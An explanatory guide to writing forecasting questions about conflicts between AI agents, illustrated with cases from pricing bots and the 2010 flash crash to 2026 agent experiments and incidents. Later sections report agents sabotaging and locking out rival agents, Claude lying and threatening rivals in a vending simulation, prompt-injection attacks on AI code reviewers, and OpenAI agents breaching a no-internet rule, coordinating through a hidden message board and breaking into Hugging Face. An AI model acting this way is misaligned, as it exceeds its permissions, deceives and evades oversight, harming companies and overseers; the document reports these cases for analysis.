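# How to write forecasting questions about conflicts between autonomous AI agents

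## What a forecasting question needs, and why conflicts between AI agents are hard to ask about

A forecasting question is about a future event, and people answer it with a probability. Forecasters post and revise their probabilities while the question is open, and someone later checks what happened and declares the outcome. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, publishes such questions on science, geopolitics, artificial intelligence and many other topics. It combines the answers into a community forecast and scores each forecaster's accuracy. On prediction markets such as Manifold, people instead trade shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the forecast.

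Forecasting depends on people agreeing afterwards about whether the event took place. They nearly always agree about elections and share prices. Clashes between AI agents are harder because people disagree about what "agent" and "clash" mean, and the companies involved hold much of the evidence on their own servers. Here, an AI agent is an AI system that carries out several steps towards a goal through tools, permissions or accounts that someone has given it, such as a program that compares suppliers and places a company's orders.

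### An ordinary question, taken apart

In September 2024, Metaculus asked whether the US Department of Agriculture would close a recall of liquid egg products before October 1. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) includes the full entry. The question is a good example because so little about it is open to argument.

The headline is the one-line version that most people see. The background gave newcomers the facts: on June 30 the firm had recalled about 4,620 pounds of egg product because the label failed to mention milk, an allergen. Then came the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide the outcome. Yes meant that the recall's status on one page of the department's website had changed from Active to Closed when Metaculus looked at it after September 30. No meant that the page still showed Active. That page was the resolution source,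 the record that settles the matter. The fine print, which is where detailed cases go, was a single sentence ruling out any other source. (Lu also prints a question about Tesla's share price, whose fine print adds that stock splits make no difference.)

The question opened on September 17 and closed to new forecasts a day later. Its resolution date, when Metaculus expected to know the answer, was October 1. The answer was Yes. The opening date matters most to a question writer because Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* strongly discourage changing the wording after that date, since people have by then made forecasts based on the old text.

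Even this question has a small inconsistency. The headline is about closure before October 1, but the criteria depend on what the page showed when Metaculus checked it. If the department had closed the recall early on October 1, the answer would have been No under the headline and Yes under the criteria. In such a case, the criteria take precedence. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract and treats the background as context, which the criteria override wherever the two conflict.

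A yes-or-no question on Metaculus can end in four ways. Yes means events satisfied the criteria. No means they did not do so in the time allowed. Ambiguous means it is unclear what happened, because reports conflict or there are none. Annulled means the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them, for instance because one of its assumptions did not hold. Nobody receives a score on an Ambiguous or Annulled question.

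Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a rule that scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% earns nothing, while a forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the outcome is Yes and loses 132 if it is No. On average, forecasters do best under this rule by reporting exactly what they believe. The size of the penalty is one reason to word the criteria carefully, because a forecaster who reads them differently from the resolver (the person, panel or program that applies them) can lose those 132 points despite being right about what happened.

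Even questions that moderators have reviewed fail fairly often. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, report that about 8% of Metaculus questions have been annulled. They built a system that writes questions automatically and had an expert check 100 of them by hand. Three should have been annulled because the source lacked the data, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. Three cases are few, but they suggest that a question with clear terms can still fail if the data needed to resolve it are missing. Questions about AI agents are prone to both unclear terms and missing data, so their annulment rate is probably at least 8%.

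### The clairvoyance test

One check in the Metaculus guidelines comes from Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitely whether its criteria came true. The egg recall question passes, but for "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as war, since governments now prefer to announce police actions and special military operations instead of declaring war.

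Another of the guidelines' failing examples is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Metaculus objects that nobody has said how to define such a goal or how to tell one kind from another. Suppose that a scheduling agent, told to make deliveries on time, starts reserving vans it does not need. It may have acquired a goal of its own, or it may be serving the supplied goal in a way that nobody foresaw. The clairvoyant could read every log and still not know which is true, because the question does not define "goal". Questions about conflict between agents have the same problem, since the ordinary idea of a conflict depends on what each side is trying to achieve.

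Metaculus recommends replacing the vague question with several specific ones. Instead of asking about American decline, a writer can ask whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings, whether the dollar will lose its position as the leading reserve currency, and whether public debt will pass 200% of GDP. Tetlock made the same case in a master class that Edge (2015) published. He said that tournament questions must be rigorously resolvable, which makes them "micro", and that clusters of them can address the large question. Bosse and colleagues similarly let one measurable part stand for the whole. Rather than ask whether China and Taiwan will go to war, they would ask whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. "Missile" still needs a definition, but it is much easier to define than "war". A substitute question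 always misses something, such as a blockade without missiles, and the writer has to decide whether that loss is tolerable.

A question can pass the clairvoyance test and still be unresolvable in practice, because the answer may depend on what happened inside a private server that the resolver can't see. Metaculus turns down most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. The checklist that Bosse and colleagues use also includes whether ten people who looked at the question and its source would broadly agree on the outcome.

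Most of Metaculus's other drafting rules serve one of these two tests. Under them, a question writer should define every term that the outcome depends on, even if it seems pedantic, and should anticipate edge cases and state how each one resolves. The writer should also name a fallback in case the source stops publishing, and make the headline match the criteria so that it doesn't mislead people who read nothing else. The egg question breaks the headline rule slightly and the fallback rule entirely, because its fine print excludes every source but one. That is forgivable in a two-week question that relies on a government web page, but a question that runs for years needs better protection against losing its source.

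### How questions go wrong

The most familiar fault is ambiguity, where a term has several reasonable meanings and the text does not specify which one applies. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. When the date came, the two parties could not tell whether it had happened. One candidate was a company's test kitchen that had at first given the food away, so it was unclear whether "restaurant", "regularly" and "sell" applied. They appointed an arbiter, who was still unsure after ruling. Terms specific to AI can also be ambiguous. In Metaculus' *Will an AI-created song chart in the top 20*, the Billboard chart defines "top 20", but the headline alone does not specify whether a song by a human writer with a synthetic voice is "AI-created".

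A question is underspecified if its criteria don't cover something that could well happen, even though its wording may be clear. *Best practices for question writing*, an online guide to technical forecasting questions, gives the example of a question that resolves Yes if a journal article finds commercial speech recognition better than human listeners. The criteria don't cover an article in which the software does better than people in a few domains and worse in most.

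One problem described in the same guide is the trivial pathway, where the outcome depends on something unrelated to what the writer wanted to learn. For example, a forecast of when a program will play the video game Angry Birds at a superhuman level depends on whether anyone with money and skill will bother to try, more than on the game's difficulty, because few people enter the yearly competition. Similarly, if any conflict between two AI agents counts, a hobbyist can stage one in an afternoon, and the question can resolve Yes regardless of how agents behave in real use.

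A question can also resolve on a technicality. The guide adapts a question from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, on whether an incident would kill anyone in the South China Sea, where several states dispute the waters. A battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat would have resolved it Yes. Gil recounts a contract on the betting exchange Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the contract resolved No because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give any.

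That contract was clearly worded, but Gil classes it as a misaligned question, one whose letter departs from its spirit. He adds that tighter wording leaves an arbiter less discretion, which is usually good, but also stops a sensible arbiter from rescuing a question whose criteria miss the point. The North Korean case is probably the most instructive of these for questions about AI agents, because a company whose agent has just done damage may be as unwilling to confirm it as the Department of Defense was. A question that requires the company's confirmation could then resolve No even though everybody knows the event happened.

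### A faulty question about AI agents

People already forecast related events. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, which has traded at 21%, requires several facts to be established on the balance of evidence, including that the company was worth over $10 billion and that its own staff started the agent without intending harm. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on two Metaculus questions about AI malfunctions before 2032. Their criteria exclude disasters that humans ordered or caused through negligence.

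These questions involve only one AI system. People are interested in what happens between two because companies now let agents buy, negotiate, write code and answer customers, so agents with different owners increasingly meet. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also run an experiment with rival agents. An insurer, a regulator or a firm deciding how much authority to give its purchasing agent would like to know how often meetings between agents will go badly.

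A first attempt at the question might be: "Will there be an AI-versus-AI incident before 2028?" It makes a decent headline and a hopeless question. A Yes needs five facts at once:

1. Two separate systems took part.
2. Both acted autonomously, without a person choosing or approving what they did.
3. They were in conflict, as opposed to merely malfunctioning near each other.
4. Something of consequence followed.
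5. Public documents show all of this.

In an invented example, a newspaper reports in the spring of 2027 that a supermarket chain's purchasing agent and a dairy's sales agent spent a night cancelling each other's orders, and that forty shops ran out of milk. Both firms may rent the same model from the same developer, which would make it unclear whether there were two systems or two copies of one. An employee may have clicked "approve" on the first cancellation. The agents may have been working against each other, or one may have misread a date while the other kept correcting it. The shops lost some sales, but nobody has defined how much harm counts as an incident. The newspaper is relying on one unnamed employee, and the logs belong to two companies with little reason to publish them.

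Doubts like these compound. If a resolver were 80% sure of each of the five facts, and the doubts were independent, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The real chance would be higher, because the resolver could confirm several facts from one good set of published logs. Still, the question could easily fail to resolve Yes after an episode that most readers would call a clash between AIs.

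A No is no easier to establish, because the resolver has to conclude that nothing of the kind happened anywhere. Bosse and colleagues point out that a lack of reports is good evidence that a very prominent event, such as an American attack on Greenland, didn't happen, but poor evidence when the event is obscure, as a night of cancelled milk orders would be. Their automatic resolvers got a question wrong about additions to a US sanctions list, where an empty search result didn't prove that nothing had been added. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database hold only what somebody has reported, so a No at the end of 2027 could mean that no conflicts occurred or that the agents' owners didn't report them. A forecaster who sees this will spend much of their effort predicting which companies disclose their accidents.

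## Clashes between pricing, trading and driving systems

A question writer can use past events as test cases for a draft definition of a clash before the question opens. The definition needs more work if it rejects an event that nearly everyone would call a clash, or admits one that hardly anyone would.

The older cases involve automated systems rather than AI agents. An automated system is any software or machine that acts without a person choosing each action, and some of these only multiplied one number by another. They are still good test cases because outsiders have had years to establish the facts and argue about them.

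### The $23.7 million book

In April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's fruit fly laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies were listed at $1,730,045.91 by a seller called profnath and $2,198,177.95 by another called bordeebook. Eisen checked the page over the following days and worked out what was happening, as he described in his blog post *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011).

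Once a day, profnath's software set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's software set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one, so both prices rose each day.

Eisen could only guess at the reasons. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Bordeebook's rule is harder to explain, since a seller who always charges more should rarely sell anything. Eisen thought bordeebook probably didn't have the book. It had far better customer ratings than most sellers, so it could hope to attract a buyer at a higher price, buy the book from someone else and keep the difference. Either rule would have been sensible if the other seller's price had stayed the same.

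Each full cycle multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, an increase of about 27%. Starting from bordeebook's price of $2,198,177.95, one cycle gives $2.79 million and two give $3.54 million, which matches the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw at the end of the second day. Ten cycles multiply the starting price by about 10.78, which gives the peak of $23,698,655.93 reached on April 18.

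More generally, if one seller charges *a* times the other's price and the other charges *b* times the first's, each cycle multiplies both prices by *a* × *b*. If the product is above 1, prices climb until something interrupts the cycle. If it is below 1, they fall towards zero, and if it is exactly 1, they don't change. Because profnath undercut its rival by so little, any markup above about 0.17% by bordeebook would have started an upward spiral. Eisen doubted that the spiral he found was the only one.

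Nobody recorded the price at which the spiral began. If the book had started at $50 and the multipliers had never changed, profnath's price would have taken 44 cycles to reach $1.73 million. At one cycle a day, neither seller would have noticed for about six weeks.

On April 19, profnath's price fell to $106.23. Bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's, so its software was evidently still using the old rule and the interruption came from profnath's side. Eisen inferred that somebody had finally noticed. Wired's *How A Book About Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011) reports that profnath saw sense, but neither account quotes the seller. In *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, Anderson found the price back up to $237.19 on April 23. Four more daily cycles under the old rules would have put both prices above $270, so the climb had slowed a little.

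As far as anyone knows, nobody bought a copy at these prices, and the sellers lost at most a few ordinary sales. Because Amazon shows its prices to everybody, an outsider established the facts in under two weeks, and by April 22 his brother, Jonathan Eisen (2011), was recommending the post on his own blog. The retelling still introduced small errors. For example, Wired attributes the second day's $3.54 million price to profnath, although the multipliers show that it was bordeebook's.

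Whether this was a conflict depends on where one looks. The two pricing rules were incompatible, since no price above zero satisfies both. The sellers' aims were not, because one wanted to be cheapest and the other wanted a margin, and both could have had their way at $40. (Bots on Wikipedia that undo each other's edits raise a similar doubt.)

### Incident 528

The AI Incident Database lists the book as Incident 528. It defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm event in which an AI system is implicated. The case does not seem to fit this definition, because forecasters would not expect two fixed multipliers to count as AI, and there was almost no harm.

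The details of the AI Incident Database entry *Amazon Algorithmic Pricing Allegedly Hiked up Price of Reference Book to Millions* are also doubtful. It lists Amazon as the alleged developer of the system, its deployer (the party that put it to use) and the party harmed. But Eisen describes two independent sellers and doesn't identify whose pricing tools they used, though he mentions that several companies sold such tools at the time. Wired gives the entry some support, as it wrote that the booksellers were using Amazon's algorithmic pricing.

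The entry dates the incident to April 8, 2023, twelve years after it happened. The day and month are about right, since counting back ten daily cycles from the peak on April 18 gives April 8, so somebody probably typed the wrong year. Because of this error, the booksellers' incident from 2011 would meet the literal criteria of a question on whether the database would list an incident between two automated systems with a date in 2023.

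The database is still useful. People who study failures have good reason to collect cases broadly, and the editors put "allegedly" in the title. But the label "AI incident" mostly shows that somebody submitted a report and an editor accepted it under the database's inclusion rules. If a question is meant to cover only cases with AI, harm and two separate parties, its own criteria have to require each of them, and the resolver has to check them against the original reports.

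### The crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes. Two regulators investigated: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading. Their staffs published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and a final report on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reproduces the final report's main narrative.

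The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on an already volatile day, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program instructed only to keep sales at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the selling would take.

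Volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell very quickly and avoid holding much. They soon began passing the contracts among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report's figures for the worst moments: in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. A program set to sell 9% of trading volume would respond to those 27,000 trades by selling about 2,400 more contracts, even though the firms had taken only about 200 off the market.

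By 2:45:28, the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini had fallen by 5.1% in 13 minutes. Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, though firms could still submit and cancel orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and over the next 23 minutes the E-mini rose by 6.4%.

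Some individual shares and funds did much worse. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price. Many of these trades came from small investors, some of whom had left standing orders to sell if the price fell.

It is hard to find a conflict in this account. Nobody had built a program to harm the fund's program. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it, and in the later journal version they report that these firms didn't change how they traded as prices fell. The high-frequency firms and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb an order for 75,000.

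The same research also describes something closer to a contest, which happened on quiet days too. High-frequency firms were much more likely than market makers to take the last contracts at a given price just before the price moved, which left slower traders dealing at a worse price. If a question counts one firm's program profiting from another's slowness as a conflict, a vast number of episodes will probably qualify every trading day, and the question will resolve Yes almost immediately.

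The evidence was unusually good because Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade over four days, with the account on each side. However, the official report drew partly on an early version of their paper, so the two don't independently confirm each other. The CFTC also closed off academic access to the data after the first results came out, which made the work hard for outsiders to repeat. Some details remain in dispute. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never sent orders priced to trade immediately, while another research team found that half of its orders were priced that way.

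### A new culprit, five years later

On April 21, 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader from Hounslow, west London. Fortune's *U.K. trader charged with role in sparking the 2010 'flash crash'* (2015) reported that the US Justice Department had charged him with fraud and manipulation. The same day, the CFTC (2015) announced a civil case alleging that his conduct had contributed to the market conditions behind the crash. DW's *'Flash Crash' trader fights extradition* (2015) reported that US authorities had never before alleged that illegal activity played a part in the crash, and that an anonymous tip had led them to Sarao.

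Sarao was charged with spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel so that other traders see supply or demand that isn't there. He used a program that kept large sell orders in the E-mini's order book, the list of offers waiting for a taker. According to the eventual court order, as reported by Hedgeweek, the program ran for more than four hours and 25 minutes on the day of the crash and modified its orders over 81,000 times, but only 81 lots traded. The orders were worth $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of everything on offer. In 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and the CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16* (2016) records that he also admitted the civil allegations.

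Sarao probably didn't cause the crash alone. The fund's order was about 20 times the value of his, and his program's orders were gone by 2:40 New York time, five minutes before the low point. But a false order that makes up a fifth or more of the visible supply can frighten off buyers even if it never trades. "Contributed" seems about the strongest word the evidence supports.

For a question writer, the change in the official account matters more than how much Sarao contributed to the crash. In 2010, the account was that unrelated programs had made a bad afternoon worse. After 2015, it also included a program designed to mislead other traders, many of them automated. A resolver relying on the official report in October 2010 would have answered No to the question "Did one automated system act against others in the crash?" After the guilty plea, the same resolver could have answered Yes, although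 somebody would surely have objected that Sarao had acted and his program was only his tool.

### Knight Capital as a contrast

The failure of Knight Capital, an American trading firm, on August 1, 2012 is superficially similar. A faulty software update left old code active on one of the firm's servers, and for about 45 minutes its system sent the market a flood of unintended orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC set out the facts in an order 14 months later, in October 2013.

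Other firms' programs took the opposite side of Knight's trades, and some must have made a lot of money, but they were operating as usual and the fault lay entirely within Knight. A writer who identified serious clashes by the size of the loss would count Knight Capital, where one system malfunctioned, and leave out the book on flies, where two systems escalated in response to each other.

### Bait for trading bots

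In the cryptocurrency case, one side did set out to beat the other. Ethereum is a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions, and computers called validators check new transactions before they join it. Trading bots watch for purchases that are still waiting, buy the same coin first, and sell it just after the waiting purchase has raised the price. Traders call the profit from this sort of queue-jumping maximal extractable value, or MEV.

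In April 2023, two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, turned this habit against the bots. They ran their own validator and offered transactions as bait. Once the bots had committed money to trading around the bait, the brothers exploited a bug in MEV-Boost, software that most validators use, to change the transactions in their favor. They made about $25 million in 12 seconds. Prosecutors said the brothers had spent months planning it.

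The prosecution took much longer. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that the brothers were indicted in May 2024 and that Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on November 16, 2026, a year after the jury deadlocked. The acquittal came more than three and a half years after the 12 seconds in question.

What happened was mostly clear, but the jury had to decide who, if anyone, was defrauded, as Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news site, pointed out after the mistrial. Clarke found that the prosecution had not proved any material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that mattered to the victims' decisions, and without one there could be no wire fraud. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" (quoted in Toon, 2026, *Code is Law*). She said she was not ruling on whether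 the brothers had behaved rightly or had committed an uncharged crime.

Two similar-sounding questions about this case have opposite answers. Most people who read the record answer Yes to "Did one party's software take money from another party's bots by trickery?", but the answer to "Did a court find that anyone had defrauded the bots' owners?" is No. A cautious writer will be drawn to the second question because it is far easier to resolve, but its answer depends on American fraud law and on which charges the prosecutors chose. The North Korean missile contract had the same problem because its resolution depended on the Department of Defense.

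The case also involved more human planning on one side than the other. The bots took the bait automatically, but two people had designed the trap. Whether this counts as a clash between automated systems depends on how much human planning the definition allows. The question writer should decide this before the question opens, because people are likely to argue afterwards about a case involving $25 million.

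### Cars and delivery robots

Driving systems have so far produced milder cases. In the summer of 2024, driverless Waymo taxis in a San Francisco parking lot woke nearby residents at night by honking at one another. Waymo had programmed the cars to honk when another vehicle came too close while reversing. This was a sensible precaution on the street, but in a lot full of Waymo cars, each car maneuvering for a space made the cars around it honk. The residents lost sleep but suffered no other harm, and Waymo changed the software.

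As in the Amazon spiral, each machine followed a reasonable rule and the combination caused the trouble. But one company had built and was running every car involved, and the cars had nothing to compete for, so we can learn little from the case about how agents from different companies will treat each other. It would still count under a question that requires only "two or more automated systems."

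In December 2024, a Waymo car struck a sidewalk delivery robot in the Los Angeles area. The machines had different owners this time, and this is the only case here with physical contact. But there is no sign that either machine was acting against the other. They needed the same patch of road at the same moment, as two human drivers might. A resolver would also need to know whether a remote operator was steering the delivery robot, which a video of the collision can't show. If a question's definition of conflict includes such accidents, the answer will depend mainly on how many robots are on the streets, so a forecaster would do better to study traffic than the behavior of AI agents.

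## Clashes between AI agents in 2025 and 2026

The cases from 2025 and 2026 involve AI agents rather than simpler automated systems, and in a few of them one AI acted against another. Some cases are experiments in which researchers put agents together to see what they would do. Others are real-world events that affected companies and volunteers who had not agreed to take part. Experiments are good for testing a definition because the researchers have all the logs, but only real-world events help estimate the base rate, which is how often such clashes happen per year.

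### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 13, 2026) describes the rival-agents experiment. Researchers started three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and put a Python program on a fourth. They told each copy to rewrite the program in a different language, and no copy knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs for each model.

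All the models quickly treated the other agents as saboteurs and began to sabotage them in return. Agents shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's. Anthropic classed a run as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way out, while the remaining runs never settled.

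Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The 98% figure makes the runs look more peaceful than they were. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before letting them back in and making peace. Such a run would count as a truce in a question about how the conflict ended, but as an attack in a question about what the agents did to each other. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. In one of these, the Rust agent looked for a test that seemed neutral but that Rust would probably win. The other two agents accepted the result and dropped their assigned tasks, so two of the three instructions went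 unfulfilled despite the peaceful ending.

This is about as clear a clash as a question writer could hope for, with separate agents, incompatible orders, deliberate damage and full logs. But the researchers wrote the contradiction into the instructions, and the agents had the power to lock each other out. The results show what these models can do to each other when their orders conflict, but not how often such conflicts occur in practice.

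Anthropic adds that a behavior it had seen in real-world deployment inspired the test. It doesn't say what the behavior was, whose agents were involved or whether anyone lost anything. Anthropic's engineering blog describes a possibly related case, in which a team of Claude agents got stuck compiling the Linux kernel. Each agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Those agents shared a goal, so they were interfering with each other rather than in conflict. If the undisclosed behavior was more like the test than this case was, outsiders can't date or count at least one real clash, and a base rate built from public cases is too low.

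Anthropic's researchers also gave agents queues of jobs to run on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. As with the honking taxis in San Francisco, no agent acted against another, but together they made the system nearly useless to all of them.

Vending-Bench Arena is a simulation that has AI models run competing vending machine businesses. Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports for the Cooperative AI Foundation that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and the behavior disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. Developers can change a model's behavior between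 versions, so forecasters should be wary of assuming that its successor will act the same way.

### Agents of Chaos

In February 2026, *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, described a test closer to everyday use. Six agents ran for two weeks on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to email, chat and other tools. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner and its own virtual machine, and they could talk to people and, in some cases, to each other on the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers then tried to make the agents fail.

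The researchers found many failures, but most began with a person. In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its whole email account. The researcher approved, and Ash lost access to its mail.

Less happened between the agents, and what did happen was less like a fight. Agents passed unsafe practices to one another and shared libelous claims. Both are worth worrying about, especially now that 2.6 million agents have registered on Moltbook, a social site for AI agents. But an agent that spreads an unsafe practice isn't attacking the agent that picks it up, and the victim of a libelous claim is whoever it is about.

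Shapira and colleagues say that people initiated most of the agents' actions. Even when told to act on their own, the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions. The setup also ignored OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent. The researchers showed that these failures can occur but did not try to estimate how often. The study is mainly useful to question writers for testing whether a draft definition wrongly counts gossip and imitation as conflict.

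### An attacking bot meets an AI reviewer

GitHub is a site where programmers store code and strangers can propose changes to it. In late February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking the automatic checks that projects run on these proposals. Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw* that the account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" powered by Claude Opus 4.5.

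The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used security scanner made by Aqua Security. The attacker used a stolen credential to make Trivy's repository private, delete years of releases and send a suspicious file to a marketplace for software extensions.

Another target, a project called ambient-code, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review proposed changes. The attacker submitted a change containing instructions that told the reviewer to alter the project and post a false approval. Claude refused and posted a warning to the maintainers. A subtler second attempt also failed, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39. The project had also limited the reviewer's tools, so Claude could not have changed any files even if it had been fooled.

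Datadog, a software company, was also a target. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper write that the company's AI code reviewer raised an alert about 33 seconds after the first malicious proposal arrived. The attacker tried again 18 minutes later and got code to run, but Datadog's other protections limited the result to one harmless addition. About two hours after the first attempt, the attacker planted instructions in two reports to another Datadog project, where a Claude tool that sorts incoming reports ignored them both times.

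This is probably the best live case so far, because an attacker targeted an AI reviewer, the reviewer refused, and the refusal is on record. It is unclear whether the attacker was autonomous. Sharma treats it as an autonomous bot, while Hamsen and colleagues write more carefully that it "claimed to be an AI agent". A person could have written that description and chosen the targets. If the description was true, Anthropic developed the models behind both the attacker and the reviewer.

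The two accounts also count differently. Sharma dates the campaign from February 21 and lists at least seven repositories. Hamsen and colleagues date it from February 27 and find nine. Sharma's own introduction has the attacker running code in at least four targets, but the summary further down has at least six. A question with a threshold of five compromised projects could go either way depending on which paragraph the resolver read. (Sharma's company also sells protection against this sort of attack, which is a reason to check the figures.)

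An AI reviewer does not always stop an attack. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* describes a February attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, whose Claude-based sorter followed the attackers' instructions in the title of a report. They used the resulting access to install OpenClaw on about 4,000 developers' systems. Nothing suggests that the attackers were AI agents, so the case has an AI on only one side. Hamsen and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of getting at least one such instruction past Opus 4.6. More than 10,000 public projects use the same Claude tool, so attackers have many chances.

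### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The largest case of the year began when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. The agents had orders to work separately and no permission to use the internet. They worked together and went online anyway, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. No human directed the break-in, unlike in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign disclosed in 2025, where a hacking group was using Claude.

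Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

- May 12: During a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a store of software packages inside OpenAI. More agents found it, and the store became an unofficial message board.
- June 27: A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.
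- July 4 to 8: The agents' activity knocked Artifactory offline. OpenAI rebuilt it and erased the message board in the process, but by July 8 the agents had made a new one and regained internet access.
- July 9 to 13: The agents carried out the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the total at roughly 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them on July 11.
- July 16: The break-in became public through Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had detected it earlier that week and blamed an autonomous AI agent system, but did not know which model was behind it.
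- July 19 and 20: An alert prompted OpenAI to investigate its own agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them, which is how OpenAI learned that the intruder was its own.
- July 21: OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.
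- July 27 and 28: Hugging Face published a technical timeline. OpenAI added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.
- August 5: OpenAI described the message board at Black Hat, a security conference.
- August 26: OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

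Even for an incident documented in this much detail, the start date depends on how the start is defined. Hugging Face's timeline begins with the agents' escape from their test environment on July 9, but according to OpenAI, the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11.

The outside check, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was narrow. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked only at July 7 to 13, a period that OpenAI chose. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

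This case also shows the risk of excluding tests from a question. An exclusion meant to keep out laboratory exercises such as Anthropic's would also rule out the Hugging Face intrusion. Excluding only events whose effects stayed inside a test environment would work better.

### Whether AI was on the defending side

The AI attack on Hugging Face is an example of AI against AI only if AI also helped defend the company. The company's disclosure partly settles whether it did. A monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security signals from noise flagged the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models refused to process the attack data, so staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

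It is less clear whether AI stopped the intruder. In its July statement, OpenAI credits Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with detecting and stopping the activity. Hugging Face says that AI detected and analyzed the attack, but does not say that AI revoked the credentials or rebuilt the compromised machines. It also says it has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a human responder within minutes, which suggests that people contained the attack.

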